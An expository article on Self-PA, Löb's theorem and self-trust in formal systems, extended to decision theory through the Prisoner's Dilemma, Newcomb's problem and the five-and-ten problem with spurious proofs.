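# Self-PA and self-prediction in decision theory, and how they differ from precommitment

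## What does "Self-PA" mean, and what has it to do with choice?

Self-PA is a system of arithmetic whose axioms include the claim that everything the system proves is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named it in an August 2008 blog post. The system is inconsistent, so one can prove any statement in it, true or false. Yudkowsky was interested in the mistake behind it, which is to trust a conclusion because one has reached it oneself.

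Self-prediction is an agent's belief or proof about what it will itself choose. People usually have some idea of what they are about to choose, and others may act on their own predictions of it. A lender, for example, may make a loan because she expects the borrower to repay. Two agents who each foresee the other's choice might manage to cooperate even if nobody enforces their agreement. Precommitment is the better-known way to achieve this. An agent that precommits acts beforehand to remove a later option or make it less attractive, whereas self-prediction removes no options. An agent that relies on self-prediction needs some reason to expect that it will still cooperate when the time comes, and the prediction alone is not much of a reason.

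### Proof and truth

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms and rules for proving statements about the natural numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A machine can check a proof without understanding the statements. A statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is true because of how the numbers are, whether or not anyone has proved it. Logicians call a proof system sound if everything it proves is true.

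Most mathematicians believe that PA is sound. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, bases that belief on experience, since what PA proves has so far always turned out true and people generalise from this. A proof would be more reassuring, and the obvious place to look for one is PA itself. Arithmetic can express claims about PA's proofs because Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers. For any arithmetical statement T, another arithmetical statement, written □T, amounts to "PA proves T". The claim that PA is reliable about T is then □T → T, or "if PA proves T, then T". To claim that PA is sound is to claim this for every T.

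### PA, PA+1 and Self-PA

*You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers adding □T → T to PA as a new axiom for every statement T. Löb's theorem, a result about what such systems can prove about their own proofs, seems to make every statement provable once these axioms are added. This is puzzling because the axioms look true and safe to add. Nobody knows of a false theorem of PA, or of a case in which the ordinary rules of logic lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

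He answers that it does not, provided one keeps track of which system "proves" refers to. In the new axioms, □T still means that PA, the old system without the additions, proves T. He calls the enlarged system PA+1, and none of its axioms mentions PA+1. Self-PA has axioms of the same form, but in them □T means "Self-PA proves T", so they are about the system they belong to. Löb's theorem makes Self-PA inconsistent, but not PA+1. In Yudkowsky's shorthand, a system "trusts" another if it has axioms stating that whatever the other proves is true. In that sense PA+1 trusts PA, and Self-PA trusts itself.

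One might suspect that PA+1 trusts itself under another name. Anyone who works in PA already accepts whatever PA proves, so the new axioms seem to add nothing. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and replies that one can prove truths about the numbers in PA+1 that one cannot prove in PA. A short derivation supplies an example. One of the new axioms reads: if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. But PA already proves that 0 is not equal to 1. It follows in PA+1 that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. PA cannot deliver this result about itself. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives it, no sufficiently strong, axiomatizable and consistent theory can prove its own consistency. (The same two steps carried out in Self-PA would yield a proof of Self-PA's own consistency, which is one way to see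 that it has none.)

The two systems also differ when someone has proved that PA proves T but hasn't exhibited the proof of T. In PA+1 she can infer T in a single step. PA has no general rule that allows this, so she must find the actual proof. This restriction matters less than it might seem, because if PA is sound, "PA proves T" is true whenever PA proves it, so a proof of T exists and a long enough search will find it.

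A logician can write down Self-PA, even though its axioms have to refer to the system they define. One reader of the post asked in the comments how this was possible, and another answered with a construction. Gödel's technique of self-reference yields a sentence Φ that PA proves equivalent to the statement "PA with Φ added is consistent". Adding Φ to PA gives a theory that proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that theory must be inconsistent, although this isn't obvious at first. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, it also proves every instance of its own soundness.

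None of this makes it a mistake to believe that PA is sound. A comment on LessWrong's rerun of Yudkowsky's 2008 post, *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can’t Trust Yourself*, points out that PA cannot prove that PA proves only truths, but somebody who reasons outside PA can easily take it as a premise. Löb's theorem blocks the general premise "I can prove only things which are true", but it doesn't rule out a system that proves only truths.

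### Three calculators

For readers who don't know the logic, Yudkowsky describes three pocket calculators. Someone presses the buttons for 2 + 3 on each. One calculator works out what 2 + 3 is and displays 5. Another works out what it will display when someone presses those buttons. If it displays 54, Yudkowsky's example, it has correctly answered the question it was built to answer, but any other number would have been equally correct.

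The remaining calculator works out what the plain adding machine displays, perhaps by tracing that machine's circuits transistor by transistor, and also gets 5. It may even be faster on some sums, if it can prove that a shorter calculation always gives the same result as the original circuit. So the problem comes from asking a question to which any answer would be correct just because the calculator gave it, and not from having a calculator reason about calculators.

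In the post, PA corresponds to the adding machine, PA+1 to the machine that studies the adding machine, and Self-PA to the machine that consults itself. The last pairing is somewhat loose, because the self-consulting calculator displays one number and is consistent, whereas in Self-PA one can prove that 2 + 3 is 5, that it is 54, and that it is neither. In both, the facts of addition no longer determine the result. The calculator may be the better model for choice, since an agent ends up doing only one thing.

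### A distinction made for ethics

Yudkowsky introduced Self-PA in a series of posts on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. He did not intend it as a point about cooperation or commitment. He had been trying to get readers to separate "do the right thing", "do the human thing" and "do my own thing", and said he had failed. He came to suspect that he found the separation easy because he had practised a parallel one in logic, between believing particular proofs in PA, believing that PA is sound, and believing that you yourself are sound.

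In his view, judging an act right means being moved by particular values and moral arguments, much as someone working in PA accepts a statement after seeing a specific proof of it. This doesn't give people a general licence to do whatever they prefer. Similarly, he advises that people should be able to support a belief by pointing to a specific argument within a specific framework, never just to the fact that they believe it.

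Yudkowsky acknowledged a gap in this. A human being, unlike PA, can ask why she should rely on her framework, and any answer is likely to use that framework. He admitted that he relied on induction when he argued that induction tends to work. He had been unable to show that this was inconsistent and suspected that it might be valid. He thought the distinction between trusting a fixed framework and trusting oneself was important "even if Löb turns out not to apply directly". Self-PA was therefore an analogy from its first use, which was outside arithmetic. Not all of his readers found the analogy useful in ethics, and one objected that he would do better to state human values as a preference and admit to being a relativist. That objection is to his moral theory and does not undermine the distinction between the three systems.

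### Two problems about choice

To extend the distinction from belief to choice, we need cases where it matters what an agent expects itself to do, or what others expect it to do. Decision theorists have two standard ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists their payoffs in points, with the row player's first.

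| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 2 points for defecting and none for cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a common view that the puzzle shows a conflict between individual and group rationality. The entry adds that the conflict doesn't depend on selfishness, because a group whose members rationally pursue any goals may succeed less than if they had not.

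The payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about, including sympathy for the other player. Readers of the usual story about two arrested criminals tend to forget this and add loyalty or guilt on top of the payoffs. Yudkowsky's post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, of 3 September 2008, removes that temptation by setting humanity against a machine that values only paperclips. Whatever the machine does, humanity saves a billion more lives by defecting, and the machine gets two fewer paperclips. The two sides have never met and will never meet again, so neither has a reputation to protect.

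One reader tried to rescue cooperation by proposing that a bomb be attached to each side's stock of the substance they are bargaining over, with the other side holding the remote control. This precommitment changes the payoffs so that neither side benefits from defecting. Another reader replied that philosophers do not usually accept such solutions, because the author can restate the example to exclude them. The dilemma then returns, and the players have only their reasoning to rely on.

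In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and has put the million in the closed box only if it foresaw that she would take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, agents who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000. Yet because the contents are fixed before she chooses, any agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have got from the closed box alone.

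Three theories divide over this case:

- Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. It recommends both boxes, since nothing the agent does now can change their contents.
- Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It recommends the closed box alone, because taking it is strong evidence that it is full.
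- Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts that procedure. It also recommends one box, on the ground that the predictor's forecast depended on the same procedure.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma CDT recommends defection. The advice of the other two depends on how closely the players' decisions are related.

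### The name in a discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma

No decision theory in the literature is called Self-PA, but the term appeared once in an argument about cooperation, about two weeks after Yudkowsky coined it. On 4 September 2008, according to the later thread *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he published a sequel in which humanity and the paperclip machine play exactly 100 rounds. Classical game theory prescribes defection in every round. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both sides defect. Both know this in round 99, so they can't affect round 100 and defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yudkowsky asked whether anybody really believed this was the rational way to play, when both lives and paperclips are lost in each round of mutual defection.

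Mike Blume, a commenter, wrote that he was "almost seeing shades of Self-PA here", except that this Self-PA cooperates. He assumed that the other agent, a machine, was perfectly rational, and that whatever he ended up choosing would be perfectly rational too. He called the second assumption Self-PA. He thought it followed that his choice would match the machine's, which left only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and he preferred mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky called the comment perceptive in his reply.

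That is weak evidence of a usage, since Blume's remark is only a few lines long and Yudkowsky's approval is even shorter. In the same thread Yudkowsky referred to "my timeless decision theory", so he already had a different name for the theory he meant to defend. Another commenter drew a similar parallel without using the word. He wrote that asking how one rational agent reasons about another is like asking whether a formal logic can prove statements about that logic. The parallel between proof and choice had evidently occurred to more than one person, but nobody in the thread worked it out.

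### Forecasting a choice and licensing it

Blume's assumption, that whatever he chose would be perfectly rational, can mean two quite different things.

It can be a forecast, in which the agent ranks its options by a fixed standard and predicts that it will take the best one. The standard is fixed in the sense that one can state it without mentioning which option the agent will in fact choose. For example, under a textbook definition of rational choice, an act is rational if no other available act would, by the agent's own beliefs, lead to an outcome it prefers. The prediction may be useful. An agent that follows EDT in Newcomb's problem can predict that it will take one box, conclude that the million is almost certainly there, and begin to plan how to spend it. But the ranking comes first and does not depend on the prediction. If the agent took both boxes after all, the prediction would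 be false, but one box would still have been the better choice by EDT's standard.

The agent can also use the assumption to justify its choice, counting an option as rational because it is the option that it will choose. It then concludes that defecting is rational if it expects to defect, and that cooperating is rational if it expects to cooperate. Raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 500 would not change this reasoning, because the reasoning doesn't use the payoffs. Like the calculator that displayed 54, the agent will be right by its own standard whatever it does.

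The table below compares the agents with the systems of arithmetic and the calculators. The last column is an analogy; Yudkowsky did not extend his comparison to agents that choose.

| System | Calculator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| PA | Works out 2 + 3 | Ranks options by a fixed standard |
| PA+1, which trusts PA | Works out what the adding machine displays | Ranks options by a fixed standard and predicts that it will comply |
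| Self-PA, which trusts itself | Works out what it will itself display | Counts an option as rational because it will choose it |

Only the agent in the bottom row resembles Self-PA. The match in the middle row is imperfect, since PA+1 contains claims about a different system, while the forecasting agent makes a prediction about itself. That prediction is harmless because it depends on the ranking without affecting it.

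We can tell the two agents apart by asking which act would have been rational if the agent had been going to choose differently. The answer is the same for the forecasting agent, but for the self-licensing agent it changes with the choice. Neither has precommitted to anything, since each can still take every option in the table at its original payoff.

The two readings have different consequences for Blume's argument for cooperation. If each player's choice is rational because that player makes it, one player may rationally cooperate while the other rationally defects, so "we shall choose alike" does not follow from "we are both rational". That inference needs a standard that is the same for both players and picks out a single act. Blume used such a standard when he preferred mutual cooperation to mutual defection by comparing 3 points with 2. The self-trust that reminded him of Self-PA therefore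 adds nothing to the case for cooperating, and any force his argument has must come from the claim that such a standard governs both players.

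## Why does a system that trusts itself prove everything?

Self-PA is inconsistent because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier. Gödel had already shown that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove a sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove this sentence", so that sentence is true. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to "PA proves this sentence". The definition doesn't settle the question, because the sentence is true if PA proves it and false if PA doesn't, and neither possibility looks absurd.

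Löb showed that PA proves every such sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the more general result from which this follows. For any arithmetical statement P:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Here □P again means "PA proves P". Henkin's sentences are a special case, because □P → P is half of the equivalence that defines them.

Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would readily accept that if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But by the theorem, if PA could prove this conditional, it would also prove the conjecture itself. In general, PA proves □P → P only when it already proves P, and then the conditional is trivial. Church (2022), in the lecture notes *Provability Logic*, calls theories with this property "maximally modest".

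### Löb's proof

The proof needs three facts about provability in PA:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. One can reproduce in PA any successful check of a proof.
- **Distribution:** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A can join them into a proof of B, and PA is strong enough to prove this about its own proofs.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, now as a statement that PA proves.

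Necessitation applies only to theorems. It does not give A → □A, which would mean that every true statement has a proof.

The proof also needs a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → P), so that L means roughly "if PA proves this sentence, then P". Gödel's technique of self-reference gives such an L for every P. If PA also proves □P → P, then it proves each line of the table.

| Line | PA proves | In words | Reason |
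|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | If L holds and PA proves L, then P. | Half of the equivalence for L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | PA proves line 1. | Necessitation |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | If PA proves L, it proves "if PA proves L, then P". | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | If PA proves L, and proves that it proves L, then it proves P. | Distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If PA proves L, it proves that it proves L. | Internal necessitation |
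| 6 | □L → □P | If PA proves L, it proves P. | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | If PA proves L, then P. | Line 6 and the assumption □P → P |
| 8 | L | L holds. | Line 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 9 | □L | PA proves L. | Necessitation, from line 8 |
| 10 | P | P holds. | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any P, even a false one. Only line 7 uses the assumption, to get from "PA proves P" to "P". In ordinary language, people tend to make a similar step without noticing. That is how Curry's paradox works, in which "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that he does. The paradox uses "is true" instead of "PA proves", and going from "P is true" to "P" needs no separate proof. In PA, one has to prove that "PA proves P" implies P before using that step.

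Yudkowsky set his readers a puzzle whose solution depends on where an assumption comes from. By the deduction theorem of ordinary logic, if one can prove F after assuming H, then H → F is a theorem. Löb's theorem appears to get us from □C → C to C, so (□C → C) → C should be a theorem for every C. It would then follow by elementary logic that every statement without a proof is true, including 2 = 1.

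The mistake is to apply Löb's theorem, which requires a proof of □C → C, when the puzzle only assumes □C → C. The assumption is enough to reach line 8, but L then depends on it. PA has not proved L, so necessitation does not apply and line 9 fails. A commenter who went through the steps objected to the same kind of move, putting a □ in front of something derived from the assumption.

### Self-PA and PA+1

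The proof also works for any theory that contains PA and has axioms that a machine can recognise. *Löb's theorem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, adds that the proof works for every predicate that satisfies the three conditions, even if it isn't the standard provability predicate.

Let □ mean "Self-PA proves", and let P be 0 = 1. The sentence L is then "if Self-PA proves this sentence, then 0 = 1". Lines 1 to 6 show that if Self-PA proves L, it proves 0 = 1. Line 7 requires "if Self-PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". A consistent theory could not prove this about itself, but Self-PA has it as an axiom. The remaining lines follow, so Self-PA proves 0 = 1. It also proves that 0 is not equal to 1, because PA does, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

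Self-PA has an axiom □T → T for every statement T, so we can put 2 + 3 = 54 for P and derive it directly, without going through the contradiction. Even a theory that contains PA and has only one such axiom about itself, for a single statement T, proves T. This is harmless if T is 2 + 2 = 4, but if T is Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, the theory proves it without using any facts about primes.

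The same argument breaks down in PA+1. Let □ mean "PA proves" again, and let L be "if PA proves this sentence, then 0 = 1". PA proves lines 1 to 6, so PA+1 does too. The new axiom, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", gives line 7, and L follows at line 8. But line 9 needs a proof of L in PA, and the proof we have uses an axiom that PA lacks. This is the step that failed in Yudkowsky's puzzle. If L were about proofs in PA+1 instead, line 9 would be correct, but line 7 would need the axiom "if PA+1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which PA+1 doesn't have.

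Since 0 = 1 is false, "if PA proves L, then 0 = 1" amounts to "PA does not prove L", so L is Gödel's sentence. PA cannot prove L, but the incomplete argument still proves it in PA+1, at line 8. PA+1 also proves that PA is consistent, in two steps from the new axiom about 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this itself. If PA proved that it doesn't prove 0 = 1, it would trivially prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, here as a special case of Löb's.

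The failure of one derivation of 0 = 1 doesn't show that PA+1 is consistent, since another might succeed. The usual argument for its consistency is that if PA is sound, every axiom of PA+1 is true, and valid rules derive only truths from true axioms. Gödel's theorem applies to PA+1 too, so PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. PA+2, which extends PA+1 in the same way that PA+1 extends PA, can prove it, and the pattern continues for each later system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that such results always concern provability in a particular formal system. Someone who doubts PA gains little from these arguments, because PA+1 assumes that PA is sound.

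Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system like PA cannot prove □T → T for every T. PA may still be sound, and people may still believe that it is. Arbital suggests that our confidence in PA would increase greatly if PA proved all these statements, but that seems doubtful, since an inconsistent PA would prove them too, which makes such proofs poor evidence of soundness.

### How axioms can refer to their own system

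Writing down Self-PA's axioms requires a formula that describes those same axioms, which puzzled commenters on *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*.

Church explains the way out with a type of English sentence named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A version of it runs:

> "Is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation" is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation.

The sentence describes how to build a sentence, and anyone who follows the instructions ends up with the sentence they have just read. It therefore refers to itself without using a word such as "I" or "this sentence".

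The same construction works with numbers. Let F be any property of sentences that arithmetic can express through their codes. Let φ(x) be the formula "putting x in the gap of the formula with code x gives a sentence with property F". This formula also has a gap, at x, and a code, which we call a. Then φ(a) means that putting a in the gap of the formula with code a gives a sentence with property F. The formula with code a is φ(x), so that sentence is φ(a) itself. PA can verify this, so it proves that φ(a) holds if and only if φ(a) has property F. The definition isn't circular, because we fixed φ before working out its code. Logicians call this result the diagonal lemma. If F is "if PA proves the sentence with this code, then P", the lemma gives the sentence L used in Löb's proof.

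Choosing F to be "x is the code of a sentence S, and PA together with S is consistent" instead gives the sentence Φ in the commenter's answer, which PA proves equivalent to "PA with Φ added is consistent". Adding Φ to PA as an axiom therefore produces a theory that proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that, so the new theory is inconsistent.

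Adding a sentence to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves its negation. So Φ is equivalent to "PA does not prove not-Φ", and not-Φ is equivalent to "PA proves not-Φ". That makes not-Φ a Henkin sentence, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it and therefore already refutes the axiom we added.

This also answers Yudkowsky's opening question of how a true premise could ruin a trustworthy theory. The axioms of PA+1 are true if PA is sound, but in Self-PA the premise "if Self-PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is false, because Self-PA does prove 0 = 1. The axiom looks harmless at first, but adding it changes which theory "Self-PA" refers to.

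The commenter's theory has one axiom about its own consistency, whereas Self-PA has, for each statement, an axiom that the statement is true if Self-PA proves it. We can build this longer list by applying the same technique to the procedure that prints the axioms, so that the procedure contains a description of itself.

### Artemov's consistency proof

A later reader of the 2008 post asked how it fits with *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), in which Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, claims to prove the consistency of PA by means available in PA. Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes the usual translation of "PA is consistent" into arithmetic.

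C(x) means "x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". The usual translation, Con(PA), is the single statement that C(x) holds for every x, which PA cannot prove. Artemov objects that "for every x" covers more than the natural numbers. PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, but also of structures called nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every natural number. Since PA doesn't prove Con(PA), Con(PA) is false in some of these structures, where an extra element satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1. No real proof corresponds to that element, because real proofs are finite and have ordinary numbers as codes. David Hilbert, who in the 1920s called for consistency proofs by elementary means, was concerned with real proofs.

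Artemov therefore treats consistency as an infinite list of statements, C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, each of which PA proves. To prove the whole list in a finite space, he uses a selector proof (Artemov 2024, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*). A selector proof is a computable function that takes any n and returns a PA-proof of C(n), together with a PA-proof that the function always succeeds. He argues that mathematicians already reason like this. To prove the principle of complete induction for a formula ψ, they apply ordinary induction to "ψ holds of every number below x". This method works for every formula, and everyone accepts the principle as proved even though no single sentence of PA expresses it.

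Given a derivation in PA, his function finds a level of complexity n that no formula in the derivation exceeds. Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but for each n it can define truth for formulas up to level n. The function then goes through the derivation line by line. PA proves that each axiom in the derivation is true by this definition, that each rule leads from truths to truths, and that 0 = 1 is not true. So 0 = 1 does not occur in the derivation.

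This gives "for every x, PA proves C(x)", but not "for every x, C(x)", which is Con(PA). The *Provability Logic* entry uses this formula to show that the first does not always give the second. To get the second from the first, PA would have to prove, for all x at once, that if it proves C(x), then C(x) is true. PA can do this for one proof at a time. If t is a particular list of formulas, PA proves "if t is a proof of T, then T" by checking t. The general step would be a form of self-trust, and Gödel's theorem rules it out here.

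In *Provability of Consistency*, a survey of the work since, Artemov (2026) explains that the theorem excludes exactly those proofs in which some finite selection of PA's axioms is enough for everything the function returns. PA proves that each finite selection of its axioms is reliable, so it could then complete the argument and prove Con(PA). Artemov's function needs more and more axioms as the formulas become more complex. PA is thus related to its finite parts roughly as PA+1 is to PA, and it can prove that each of them is reliable without proving its own reliability.

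Artemov himself describes an awkward case, a function that checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the function returns a record of the check as its proof of C(x). If it does, the function derives C(x) from the contradiction, from which anything follows. PA proves that this function always succeeds, so it meets the formal definition of a selector proof. But the function would succeed even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov agrees that this is no proof of consistency and excludes it by an informal judgement about what the function's output means. He argues that logicians make similar judgements when they reject contrived consistency formulas, such as J. B. Rosser's, which PA can prove.

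That reply is fair, but it relies on the informal argument to persuade people. The argument will not convince someone who doubts PA's axioms, because the proof that an axiom is true at its level relies on the axioms themselves. Artemov has the narrower aim of showing that an ordinary mathematical proof of PA's consistency uses no assumptions from outside PA.

In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out to Artemov that PA cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA) or any stronger theory. This limit also applies to PA+1, which is at least as strong as PA + Con(PA). A contradiction in PA + Con(PA) amounts to a PA-proof that PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proved that, for every x, PA proves "x is not such a proof". If some x were such a proof, PA would also prove that it is, so PA would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA would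 prove "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that PA is inconsistent, which is impossible if PA is sound.

How much all this matters depends on what one counts as a statement of consistency. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) argues that logicians concluded too quickly that Gödel's theorem had ended Hilbert's programme. In the 2026 survey he goes further, claiming that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to artificial intelligence that verifies itself. But he grants that Con(PA) and his list are equivalent when interpreted in the ordinary natural numbers, and differ only in what PA can prove.

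The result does not change anything for Self-PA. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so PA still does not prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and a theory that has the corresponding axiom about itself is still inconsistent.

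## What goes wrong when an agent treats whatever it chooses as rational?

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. With a fixed standard, it ranks $10 above $5 and predicts that it will take the $10. If it relies instead on the premise "if I choose X, X is rational", it can't work out which note to take, because the premise implies only that whichever note it chooses is rational. Even if it adds the premise that it chooses only rational acts, its premises are still consistent with either choice being the one it makes and being rational.

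An agent can break the tie by obeying any proof of what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes such an agent. In a simple version, the agent takes $5 if PA proves that it will take $5, and otherwise takes $10. By this rule, if PA proves that the agent takes $5, then it takes $5. PA can prove that conditional too, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes $5, and it does. If we swap the two amounts in the rule, the same argument leads to $10, so the payoffs play no part in either case. By analogy, this agent is about as close as a chooser can come to Self-PA, although PA stays consistent here because the agent makes the proof true by obeying it.

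In the discussion *pitfalls with proofs*, a critic argued that the statement to prove should be about what the agent does when someone shows it that very proof. The reply was that a general willingness to obey proofs is enough. That is true for the agent above, which looks for a proof of only one statement. An agent that obeyed whichever proof it found first would be harder to trap. It might find a proof that it takes $10 before it found a proof that it takes $5, and PA would have to prove its own consistency to rule out that both proofs exist.

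### The five-and-ten problem

A more sensible agent judges acts by a fixed standard, money. It works out what follows from each act and takes the one that pays more, yet it can still end up with the $5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows how with two short programs. The world program pays the agent whatever note it takes. The agent program spends some time searching for proofs that "if the agent takes $5 it gets x, and if it takes $10 it gets y", with x and y each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Each program can refer to the other's code by the same technique that lets Self-PA's axioms refer to themselves.

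Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof, or another that ranks $5 above $10, and takes $5.
2. The world program pays it $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take $10, so the "if" part of the second half is false. In ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after it, so the second half is true as well.
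4. Therefore, if PA proves S, S is true. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of the two programs, so PA can prove this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes $5.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but this agent stops searching after a while. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for searches with limited resources.

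The agent's reasoning is valid, and everything PA has proved is true. PA also proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10" from the world program. The two conditionals about $10 are both true because the agent doesn't take $10. But the agent needed to know what would happen if it took the other note, and the logician's "if" doesn't express that. Thinking for longer won't help, because the proof has no error and the agent's choice keeps its conclusion true.

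The example may look rigged because the agent takes $10 by default and needs a proof only to take $5. *Embedded Agency* admits that this is slightly unfair. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* considers an agent that acts only if it finds a proof of one arbitrary statement, and doubts that a result about such an agent is interesting. The objection has some merit. If the agent instead goes through proofs from the shortest up and acts on the first one that shows what each note yields, it takes $10, because the world program makes it easy to prove that each note is worth its face value.

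That success depends on the world being simple, though. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) imagines adding a long, pointless computation to the branch of the world program that pays the larger sum. An honest proof must trace that computation, but a spurious proof may be shorter because it doesn't require computing what the better act does. If the branch with the long computation pays nothing instead, the agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

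In the post's main example, act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields 10. A separate search program gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks. If the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent performs that act. The program searches only for a proof that act 1 yields 5 and every other act yields at most 5. Such a proof would lead the agent to choose act 1, which would make the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem this proof exists, so the agent gets 5 after checking a valid argument. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who had helped prompt the example, compared the program's selectiveness to motivated scepticism and noted that the program could get the agent to do anything.

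### Repairs and their costs

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, traces the problem to comparing acts. To compare them, an agent needs a conditional about the act it won't take, and that conditional can be true merely because the agent doesn't take the act. A satisficer avoids this because it looks only for an act that provably achieves some fixed goal. Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. The agent will take $5 only if it proves that taking $5 yields at least $7. It would then take $5 and get less than $7, which would make the proved statement false, so a sound system contains no such proof.

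The drawback is that somebody has to set the goal. If the goal is $3, the agent may settle for $5 when it could take $10. Giving the agent a fallback option and letting it switch only to an act that provably pays more doesn't help either. If the fallback is to take the $10, the agent can still switch to the $5 after proving that the fallback pays $1. The conditional "if the agent takes the fallback, it gets $1" is true because the agent switches and so never takes the fallback.

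Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that can maximise without comparing conditionals. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, goes through its acts. It performs the first act that PA proves leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it first considers the outcome of getting $10. It cannot find a proof that taking $5 yields $10, because it would then take the $5 and get only $5, making the proved statement false. It does find a proof that taking $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. Like the satisficer, it acts only on a conditional whose "if" part it then makes true.

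This method requires an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists, and it works only if there is a proof to find. It also fails as a general definition of the best act available to an agent, which Soares and Fallenstein want. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and we apply the method to a program that always returns Low. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. The method may then select Med as the best act. An agent that applies the method to itself avoids this error, because choosing an act it had proved it wouldn't choose would contradict the proof.

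Another repair adds a check before the agent compares its options. If PA proves that the agent will not perform some act, the agent performs that act at once. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes that the agent must be willing to defy a proof about what it will do. If PA is sound, the agent never has to do this, because defying the proof would make a theorem of PA false. The check still blocks the spurious proof. PA proves that taking $10 yields $10. If PA also proved that taking $10 yields $0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take $10, which it cannot do.

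This agent, which again needs an oracle, takes the $10, but PA can't prove that it will. Such a proof would also show that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the agent would respond by taking the $5. PA+1, which assumes that PA is reliable, can prove that the agent takes the $10 by the reasoning in the previous paragraph. The agent can therefore be predicted, but not from within the system it consults.

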